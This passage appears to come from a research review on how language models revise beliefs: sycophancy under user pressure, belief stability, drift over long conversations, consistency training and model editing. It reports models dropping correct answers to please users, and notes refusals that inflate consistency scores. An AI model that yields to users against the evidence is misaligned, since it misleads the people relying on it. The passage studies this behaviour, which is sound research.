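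*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports much less self-correction on short factual questions. Tran separated what the user did (ask again, agree or object) from any answer the user supplied. Objections without an alternative answer made models abandon right answers but rarely led them to correct wrong ones. When the user supplied an answer, models often adopted it, whether it was right or wrong. One test looked at 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept when asked again. Asking repeatedly, up to a fifth turn, corrected two, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75 to 95%.

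The two studies may have reached different results because they used different tasks. A model can sometimes reason its way to the right option in an exam question, but it can't use reasoning to produce a name it doesn't know. Another possible reason is that Tran's follow-up messages asked for brief answers.

### A model's own answer and outside advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied why models can seem both stubborn and easily swayed in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. In their main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose which of two latitudes was correct for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model, with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100%. The advice agreed with its choice, disagreed or gave no answer. The researchers either showed the model its first answer or hid it. Hiding the answer is impossible with people, because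 they remember what they chose.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. This difference disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma therefore favoured the answer because it was labelled as its own.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much, on average, as Bayes' rule would justify. For supporting advice, the ratio was only about 1.1. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds should fall from 4 to 4 × (0.3/0.7) = 1.7, a probability of 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave the model 37% confident, so it would switch answers.

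When choosing between two options, a Bayesian reasoner should switch to an adviser's answer only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched even when its confidence was much higher than that.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
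| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is only guessing, so the first row shows Gemma yielding to disagreement that contained no information.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain these results. They would expect a sycophantic model to give too much weight to agreement as well, and sycophancy doesn't explain why a model favours its own answer. They also found both biases in GPT-4o.

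### How training can reward yielding

When developers train a model on human ratings, they usually train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as the reward. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward will favour those answers too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how this bias passes from the ratings into the reward and then into the first model's behaviour.

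The standard method includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Suppose the model can either agree with the user or correct them, and agreeing earns *d* more reward. If β is the strength of the penalty, ideal training gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(d/β)

If *d* equals β, a model that agreed 30% of the time before this stage would agree 54% of the time after it. The result also depends on the starting rate.

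Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models abandoned correct answers to mathematical and medical questions when a user argued against them. "Preference training" teaches a model to favour the better-rated of two answers.

| Model | Pretraining | Fine-tuning on example answers | Preference training | Final model |
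|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

All three models yielded most often before any preference training. On two other tests, which measured agreement with users' opinions and excessive validation in personal advice, sycophancy rose mainly during fine-tuning on example answers. Across the three models and three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Human approval can therefore reward yielding, but it wasn't the main source of yielding in these models. Commercial models may differ because their developers use other data and methods.

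### Insistence, reasoning and wording

Newer models rarely give up well-known facts, even when the user keeps insisting. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, with written reasoning turned off. After the model's first answer, the user pushed three times for a particular answer, which was always wrong if the question had a known answer.

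| Type of question | Model adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting the user takes several clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Disputed policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The type of question explained far more of the variation than the model did, and the style of pressure explained almost none. Fallacies and emotional appeals worked no better than plain repetition, which succeeded 15.0% of the time.

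The researchers also checked whether each model could solve a puzzle without pressure from a user. On the harder puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations if they could solve the puzzle and 35.5% if they couldn't. Most of these concessions therefore occurred on puzzles the model couldn't solve even without pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna also took the test with maximum reasoning, and their concession rates on the harder puzzles fell to zero, from 19.2% for Sonnet and 12.5% for Luna.

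This experiment measured only one of the two errors. On questions with a known answer, the user never pushed for the correct one, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) also measured stubbornness. It found that GPT-5 models were less sycophantic than earlier ones and mostly not stubborn, but it used only two questions.

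Reasoning doesn't always help models resist a user's errors. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), users stated false beliefs about topics that people had searched for online. When a model was uncertain at first, it adopted the user's error more often with reasoning turned on, in 56.1% of such cases for Qwen and 39.8% for Doubao. Reasoning may help mainly when a model can work out the answer from information it already has.

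According to *Who Flips?* (2026), Kim and Khashabi found in 2025 that models often gave in to counterarguments in conversation even when they could pick the right answer in a side-by-side comparison.

#### How users word their beliefs

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 19 ways of expressing the same false belief. They used 3,462 facts and analysed 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, counting only facts that a model already knew. For each wording, they calculated

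context-following rate = answers that follow the user / (answers that follow the user + answers that follow stored knowledge)

Models followed a user's claim more when it came as a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), in formal language, in a tone suited to a child or with an appeal to authority. They followed it less when the user said it "might" be true, phrased it as a question or attributed it to a relative. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions resisted more, with some exceptions.

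Some of these differences are reasonable, because a reference book is better evidence than a relative's opinion, but a childlike tone is not evidence. When a user asks a model to *suppose* that London is the capital of France, a model that does so may just be following the instruction. Du and colleagues used only false claims, so they couldn't test whether any wording helped models tell true claims from false ones.

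Wording may have mattered more here than in the test of newer models because Du and colleagues reworded the claim itself, while Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues only put different appeals in front of an unchanged claim.

### Graded belief stability

Two beliefs can be equally strong when considered alone but differ in how well they fit with everything else a model accepts. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure this difference. Let X be the set of claims that a model does not reject, which includes claims it believes and claims on which it suspends judgement. For a believed claim P and a belief threshold t, graded stability is

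γ(P) = (number of other claims x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of other claims in X)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that t is 0.6 and X contains five claims: Paris is in France, Lyon is in France, Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway and Oslo is in Sweden. The model gives "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" a probability of 0.92 each. The Paris claim stays above 0.6 whichever of the other four claims the model takes as given, so its stability is 4/4 = 1. "Oslo is in Norway" stays above 0.6 given three of the others but drops to 0.1 given "Oslo is in Sweden", so its stability is 3/4 = 0.75.

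Logic requires the drop to 0.1, because Oslo can't be in both countries. The belief is fragile because the model hasn't ruled out the rival claim.

Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a truth probe that classified statements as true, false or neither. They estimated the conditional probabilities by applying a similar probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". They set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" among the claims that the probe classified as believed. They tested 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters and were released between February 2024 and March 2025. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

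They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. The model judged each claim true or false, and the user questioned the judgement three times without giving a reason. If u₀ is the probability of the model's first judgement at the start and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are its probabilities after each challenge, then

movement = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3

In each of the three subject areas, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models. The differences were small, with medians of 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject area, and entirely below zero in one. The formula for movement also counts gains in confidence, so a belief can move a lot without the model changing its answer.

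A model could hold on to a false belief through every challenge, so high stability isn't necessarily good. Dies and colleagues therefore present stability as a description of a model's beliefs rather than a score for developers to maximise.

### Drift over long conversations

A model's views can also shift over a long conversation or while it reads. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with potentially unsafe requests. Two models then discussed each question for up to ten rounds, either in a debate or with one trying to persuade the other. Afterwards, the researchers asked the original questions again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a view.

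| Model | Stated views changed: debate | Stated views changed: persuasion with information | Actions changed: debate | Actions changed: persuasion with information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |

The researchers also varied the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated views changed in the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Under the behavioural definition of belief, an early change in what a model says is therefore not yet a full change of belief.

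Models changed their views less when they only read texts, without any attempt to persuade them. After reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, they changed between 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2% (Grok 4) of their stated political views, generally towards the politics of the text.

These changes aren't necessarily errors, since the questions had no agreed answers and a good argument should sometimes change a model's view. Geng and colleagues tested whether relevant information caused the changes by hiding the sentences most closely related to each question. In a smaller test, Grok 4 had changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, and it still changed 83 to 90% with up to 200 such sentences hidden. The researchers concluded that the general framing of the texts mattered more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed 77 to 90% of its answers when it read only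 the related sentences, so those sentences could have been enough on their own.

### The claimed trade-off

In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) argue that models that resist drift also tend to miss legitimate changes of belief. Their test contains 2,400 simulated histories, each of a user talking to a model over 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions the user changes their mind because of new evidence, and in others no evidence appears. The model has to estimate the user's beliefs after each session, so the test doesn't directly measure how a model revises its own.

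All seven models date from 2024. The table gives their scores from tests in which they could look up earlier sessions. "Evidence sensitivity" is how often a model changed its estimate after new evidence minus how often it changed its estimate without new evidence.

| Model | Accuracy after evidence | Resistance to drift | Evidence sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
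| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Accuracy after evidence and resistance to drift rise together across all seven models (a correlation of 0.49, or 0.90 without GPT-4o), so the full set doesn't fit the claimed trade-off, although the top three models do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted drift best and also distinguished best between sessions with and without evidence.

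The drift score itself is questionable. In sessions without evidence, it is

1 − average similarity in direction between the model's predicted change and the user's actual change

If the user's belief doesn't change, the similarity is zero and the model gets a perfect score whatever it predicts. A model that correctly follows a slight shift in the user's belief gets a lower score.

Myakala and colleagues attribute the pattern to training. They suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to satisfy users, while Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, made Claude resist both manipulation and legitimate change. This is conjecture, because they compared finished models that differ in many ways and did not train the same model by two methods.

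Lee's experiments provide more direct evidence of a trade-off, but only when models can't reason before answering. When Qwen3-4B had to answer immediately, adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity cut the rate at which it abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%.

Lee also trained probes on cases where models first answered wrongly, to predict which errors they would correct. With short replies, these probes also helped predict which right answers the models would abandon, as expected if a single tendency to switch caused both. With full replies, the probes didn't improve on predictions from the models' initial confidence. Lee didn't repeat the Qwen intervention with full replies, so it might still be possible to reduce caving without losing corrections when a model has room to reason.

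## Whether strict logical consistency limits adaptability

The trade-off that Myakala and colleagues claimed concerns consistency over time. Logical consistency is different, because a model can revise its beliefs and still be logically consistent. But philosophers and computer scientists have given several reasons to think that insisting on logical consistency hinders learning.

### The case against strict consistency

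In classical logic, a contradiction entails every other claim. Suppose a reasoner accepts both "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open". The first claim entails "the bridge is open or the Moon is made of cheese", because an either-or claim needs only one true part. The second claim rules out the first part, so the Moon must be made of cheese, and the same steps would prove any other claim. A reasoner that accepts whatever follows from its beliefs therefore has to repair each contradiction before it can safely draw other conclusions, even if the contradiction is trivial and the reasoner lacks the evidence to settle it.

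Finding the conflicts can also take a lot of computation. A set of *n* claims can be labelled true or false in 2ⁿ ways, and a brute-force check may have to go through all of them to find one that fits everything the reasoner accepts. For 300 claims, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ cases a second would need about 2 × 10⁷² seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

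*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) includes "coherence at all cost" among 12 open problems with changing what a model believes. An agent that spent all its time making its beliefs coherent would never achieve its other goals. People who see something puzzling usually think about it for a while and then move on, which Hase and colleagues consider rational.

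Consistency may not always be the right goal, either. In the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson published in 1965, an author believes every claim in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable. If the book makes 100 independent claims and the author is rightly 99% confident of each, the probability that all of them are true is

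0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the book probably contains at least one mistake.

The author could restore consistency by withdrawing claims, but would lose many true ones. The author would have to cut the book to 68 claims to make it more likely than not to be free of mistakes. The 32 deleted claims would contain, on average, a third of a mistake and more than 31 truths. The author could instead deny that the book contains any mistakes, but would then have less reason to listen to critics.

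In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that logic is not a theory of how to reason. A rule of logic connects premises to a conclusion, but it doesn't determine whether someone who believes the premises should accept the conclusion or give up a premise. Harman also thought that people who discover an inconsistency and can't see how to fix it may reasonably keep the conflicting beliefs for a time, provided they avoid conclusions that depend on the inconsistency.

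Paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not entail every claim, make this idea precise. In one of them, the Logic of Paradox, a claim can be true, false or both. If "the bridge is open" is both, then "the bridge is open or the Moon is made of cheese" and "the bridge is not open" both count as true. "The Moon is made of cheese" can still be only false, so the proof above fails. Another approach is to divide claims into local contexts and require consistency only within each one. A hospital could then keep two departments' conflicting records of a patient's weight and still draw conclusions from the rest of each record.

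Language models already function despite contradictions. The models that Pham and colleagues trained on conflicting biographies still completed sentences about the people described, usually with one version or the other.

### The case for consistency

A contradiction can be useful because it shows that a belief has to change. If a reasoner believes that a bridge is open and then learns that it is closed, consistency requires it to give up one of the two claims. A reasoner that tolerates contradictions could accept the new claim, keep the old one and go on sending lorries across the bridge. Consistency also requires changes to related beliefs. Once the reasoner accepts that the bridge is closed, it can't go on believing that the bus that crosses it is running normally.

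A strict check for contradictions can still allow many changes. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game in which one player chooses a secret number and answers questions about it, while a verifier checks whether any answer contradicts an earlier one. If the answers so far establish only that the number is below 50, the player could switch from 12 to 31 without contradicting any of them.

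Beliefs that are too entrenched make change difficult. A reasoner with conflicting beliefs can choose which to give up, so it can protect a favourite belief indefinitely by always giving up others. Hase and colleagues cite Quine and Ullian's image of a web of beliefs, in which central beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones but none is immune. They ask what else would have to be true if the Moon were made of cheese. For example, the Apollo missions might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Someone who reasoned this way could hold beliefs that were fully consistent but false, like the false rules in Krestnikov's experiments.

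The preface paradox is less troubling for a reasoner with degrees of belief. Being 99% confident of each claim and 37% confident that all of them are true obeys the laws of probability. The conflict arises only if the author has to either accept each claim outright or not accept it. A model could therefore keep its probabilities consistent and still expect to be wrong about something.

The amount of computation needed to check claims for consistency also depends on how the claims are related. If 300 claims fall into ten unrelated groups of 30, checking the groups separately takes at most 10 × 2³⁰ cases, or about 11 billion, which is feasible for a computer. Programs called solvers use such structure to reduce the work, although some sets of claims remain too hard for any known method.

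### Repairing a model's answers with a solver

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, used a solver to make a model's answers more consistent without changing the model. They asked Macaw, the model with contradictory answers about sparrows, whether simple statements about 85 plants and animals were true. They stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. After every batch of questions, the solver compared all the answers with 2,612 rules, such as that dogs have tails and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. It then chose the set of answers that minimised

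λ × (total confidence of the answers it reversed) + (total weight of the rules still broken)

The number λ determines how entrenched the model's original answers are. With a higher λ, the solver reverses fewer of them and leaves more rules broken. The researchers chose λ using a separate set of questions.

They also tried reminding the model of three of its earlier answers about the same plant or animal before asking a new question. The table shows results after the model had answered all the questions. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied, and accuracy is an F1 score.

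| System | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 72.5% | 69.3% |
| Reminders chosen at random | 72.3% | 77.8% |
| Reminders chosen for relevance | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Solver | 96.0% | 85.8% |

On its own, the model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. It accepted, for example, that a poodle is a bathroom. Checking for consistency exposed some of these errors. In one case, the model accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. It had also accepted that a pine is a tree, so rejecting "plant" would have broken further rules, and the solver rejected "vertebrate" instead.

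But the solver also changed some correct answers to incorrect ones. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, which under the rules were weak evidence of being a cat. Suppose, with invented weights, that reversing the first answer has a penalty of 0.9 and that keeping it breaks four weak rules, each with a penalty of 0.3. Keeping the correct answer would have a total penalty of 1.2, so the solver would change it to say that a rat is a cat.

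Kassner and colleagues also ran a small test of whether corrections spread. After the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected all the false answers in the store, six on average. Final accuracy and consistency each rose by 2 points more than the corrected answers could explain. Without a solver or reminders, each correction would have changed only the corrected answer. However, people had selected and checked the rules, so the system's gains came from their knowledge as well as from consistency.

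### Training a model on what follows from its beliefs

The deductive closure of a set of claims is everything that follows from them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, tried to bring a model's beliefs closer to this ideal by changing its weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with a statement, either from a trusted source or written by the model.
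2. Have the model write other statements that the first one implies or contradicts.
3. Have the model estimate how likely each statement is to be true, then find the most probable way of labelling them all true or false that respects every implication and contradiction.
4. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

If *t*ⱼ is the label given to statement *r*ⱼ, the third step chooses the labels that maximise

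c × Π P(tⱼ | rⱼ)

where *c* is 1 if the labels are consistent and 0 if they are not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "whales are fish" a probability of 0.6 and "whales have gills", which it thinks follows, a probability of 0.2. Judged separately, the first claim would count as true and the second as false, but that combination is inconsistent. The remaining combinations are both true (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12), only the second true (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08) and both false (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32). The method therefore labels both claims false. Here the demand for consistency makes the model give up a false belief because of what would follow from it.

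Akyürek and colleagues had Llama-2-7B generate statements and tested it on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and things. With a consistency check, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the check, but with the same number of generated statements, it reached only 77.5%. This comparison comes close to varying consistency alone, but they measured accuracy, not belief revision.

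They also used pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as "Zendaya grew up in the United States" and "Zendaya grew up in Scotland". The original model called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs. This fell to 20.4% after training only on initial statements that the model considered likely, and to 12.0% after training that added contradictions. But removing more of these contradictions did not make the model more accurate, as accuracy was 72.2% after the first kind of training and 72.0% after the second.

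#### Adding new facts

To test updating, Akyürek and colleagues taught the model deliberately false facts, then asked questions that required it to combine those facts with other knowledge. For instance, when a country gets a new prime minister, the answer to "Who is the prime minister married to?" changes too. The table shows the percentage of these questions the model answered correctly after learning 10, 100 or 1,000 new facts.

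| Method | 10 facts | 100 facts | 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new facts | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Direct editing of the weights (MEMIT) | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Searchable store of new facts (MeLLo) | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Closure training on implications | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Closure training on implications and related knowledge | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

In the last version, the model also wrote statements that combined each new fact with its existing knowledge. This version did best of the five at every size, though it still got most questions wrong. The method trains a model on the consequences of the new facts, so the gain may come from the extra information in the training text rather than greater consistency. The method also treats every new fact as true, so the test measured how well the model applied new facts but not whether it could tell which to accept.

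Another test used a well-known weakness of language models, which often fail to reverse facts they have learned. After ordinary fine-tuning on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model could name the child from the parent only 2.2% of the time. Closure training raised this to 48.3%, but accuracy at naming the parent from the child fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could also use the method to train models on consistent falsehoods.

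### How far the effects of an edit spread

Someone who learns that a friend has moved from Paris to Rome will also conclude that the friend now lives in Italy. When a fact in a language model is edited, researchers call the related changes that should follow ripple effects. The RippleEdits test measures them with about 5,000 edits and 10 to 15 related questions for each. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that edit a model's weights got less than half of the related facts right. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

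An edit can fail to change the facts that follow from it, damage unrelated knowledge, or both. *SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods on 100 edits about well-known subjects. The edited models got 21% of the logical consequences right with AlphaEdit, 26% with SUIT and 19% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit and SUIT scored 100% on a measure called preservation, but 60% and 50% on relation specificity, which measures whether other facts about the subject stay unchanged. MEMIT scored 7% on preservation and 22% on relation specificity.

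In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), updating one fact turned some correct answers into wrong ones up to five links away in a network of related facts. These long-range errors were more persistent in larger models. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) also describes effects far beyond the facts that an edit should change. An edit's wide effects are therefore not evidence that the model has worked out the consequences of the new fact.

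#### Deciding what should change

It is often unclear what a correct edit would change. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Hase and colleagues point out that both could then be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. Consistency requires the two to share a nationality but doesn't determine which one. Edits also usually come without a source or supporting evidence, so a model has no basis for deciding whether to accept them.

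Hase and colleagues trained an 83-million-parameter model on statements about a simplified world in which some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person was educated affected the probability of each occupation. They used a separate Bayesian program to calculate exactly what the model should believe after an edit, by applying the law of total probability to the same statements.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an edit raises the probability that a woman attended a certain university to 0.95. If 60% of its graduates and 10% of people from other schools become politicians, the probability that she is a politician should be (0.95 × 0.6) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.575.

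After fine-tuning on a new fact, the model always stated that fact correctly. But when the new fact should also have changed its answer to a related question, such as one about a person's occupation, it answered correctly only 1% of the time.

Strict consistency can't explain why the model failed to carry corrections further, because the model wasn't consistent even before the edits. Its probabilities for claims and their negations often failed to add up to 1, and it seemed not to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. Larger models might do better. Hase and colleagues also suggest that a few more steps of similar training may not produce rational revision, because predicting a fixed collection of text doesn't require a model to revise its beliefs.

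### Related facts and resistance to misleading context

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a belief is more stable when a model also knows related facts. They began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%, so the model's consistent answers were not necessarily stable.

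They then collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time, with about eight related facts for each, and gave each main fact a score:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here *p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the rates for the related questions. If a model always gets the main question right but answers two related ones correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

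Xu, Zhao and colleagues took the facts that the models always got right at first and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each model lost when misled by other speakers or by text from a source such as a blog or an academic paper.

| Model | Speakers: high score | Speakers: low score | Sources: high score | Sources: low score |
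|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

Beliefs with more support from related knowledge were more stable in all four models. However, the support score measures correct answers, so a high score reflects knowledge of the subject as much as consistency among beliefs. The added context always pushed the model towards a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all context would have got a perfect result. The experiment therefore could not show whether well-supported false beliefs are harder to correct.

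The researchers also taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had not known. They trained one copy of the model to match, when given various added texts, the answers another copy gave without them. The trained copy averaged 60.6% accuracy under misleading context, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. The training did not reward the model for changing an answer when the context gave it good reason to. Xu, Zhao and colleagues warn that people could use the method to protect false beliefs from correction.

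#### Consistency as a conversation continues

A model can improve on one measure of consistency and get worse on another. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether models' beliefs stayed consistent as the context grew longer. They used multiple-choice questions to which every answer was correct, so that a model's ability to solve the problems would not affect the result. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pretraining on code and mathematics did, but it also increased their logical failures.

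The same training can make a model more consistent in one way and less consistent in another. The researchers measured stability as a context grows, but did not test whether the more stable models were slower to accept corrections.

### Training models to give the same answer

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) used it to make Gemini 2.5 Flash less sensitive to such cues. It differs from training in logical consistency because it does not require a model's beliefs to be compatible with one another.

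Consistency training can make models less responsive to correct suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained models with 2 and 8 billion parameters using four consistency training methods. They then chose questions that the models answered wrongly without help and added a cue naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue on more than half of these questions. Training reduced the influence of both kinds by about the same amount, with differences between −2 and +7 percentage points.

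The cues contained no evidence, and 80% of those in the training data suggested a wrong answer, so training favored ignoring them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin also changed one method's training answers to reward the model for following correct cues, but the method still removed about as much of the cues' helpful influence as of their harmful influence. When a model can't work out the answer and the user gives no reasons, it may have no way to tell a correct cue from a wrong one.

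The models also hadn't learned a general rule about unsupported suggestions. In training, the cue always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence.

#### Pressure and evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used real evidence instead. In one condition, a user suggested a wrong answer after the model had given a right one. In the other, a model that had answered wrongly received a reference note supporting the right answer. The researchers used preference training to teach models to resist the user's pressure, either alone or with examples of changing an answer in response to evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. "Yielding" is how often the model gave up a right answer under pressure,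 and "updating" is how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading the note.

| Questions | Resistance training: yielding | Resistance training: updating | Joint training: yielding | Joint training: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Less familiar facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
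| Mathematics (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Resistance training sharply reduced updating on fact-checking and mathematics but not on the other two sets. Joint training improved both resistance and updating on three of the four sets, so less yielding doesn't always mean less updating. In Qwen3-8B, which had yielded relatively rarely at the start, joint training improved both on only one set.

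Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components contributed to both yielding and updating, which could explain why training against one often affects the other. But the notes always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would have scored perfectly on updating.

Other studies found similar side effects. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7% of correct suggestions after answering incorrectly. A method that rewarded useful reasoning kept acceptance at 64.8 to 79.6% and still made the models resistant to wrong suggestions. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopted a position when a user supported it and when a source described as reliable did. The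 two rates tended to rise and fall together across models. They also tended to move together after attempts to reduce sycophancy, including attempts that used instructions mentioning only the user.

Models can also appear consistent by declining to answer. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) asked models to explain why they believed each of two opposing positions on a controversial issue, and scored how well the two replies agreed. Two refusals counted as full agreement. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored about 68 out of 100, but Haiku refused 30% of the requests and Sonnet only 7%. A consistency score therefore doesn't show whether a model holds a stable view or avoids stating one. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that argues for both sides may just be following instructions.

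### What a direct test would require

None of these experiments varied logical consistency alone and then measured adaptability. Kassner and colleagues added rules about the world, Akyürek and colleagues added the consequences of new facts, and consistency training teaches models to ignore certain cues. The results therefore can't show how much strict consistency itself helps or harms belief revision.

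Researchers could test directly whether strict consistency limits adaptability by training two copies of a model on the same facts and similar amounts of text, but penalising only one copy for accepting claims that can't all be true. They would then give both copies true and false reports, some with good evidence and some without, and later withdraw some of the evidence. If strict consistency limits adaptability, the penalised copy should accept fewer well-supported corrections or take longer to work out what follows from them. If it helps, that copy should apply corrections to more of the related claims without becoming more willing to accept false reports.

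Keeping the two copies equally accurate would be difficult because methods that improve consistency often change accuracy too. Researchers would also have to measure how confident each copy was in its original beliefs, or they might mistake stronger entrenchment for an effect of consistency.

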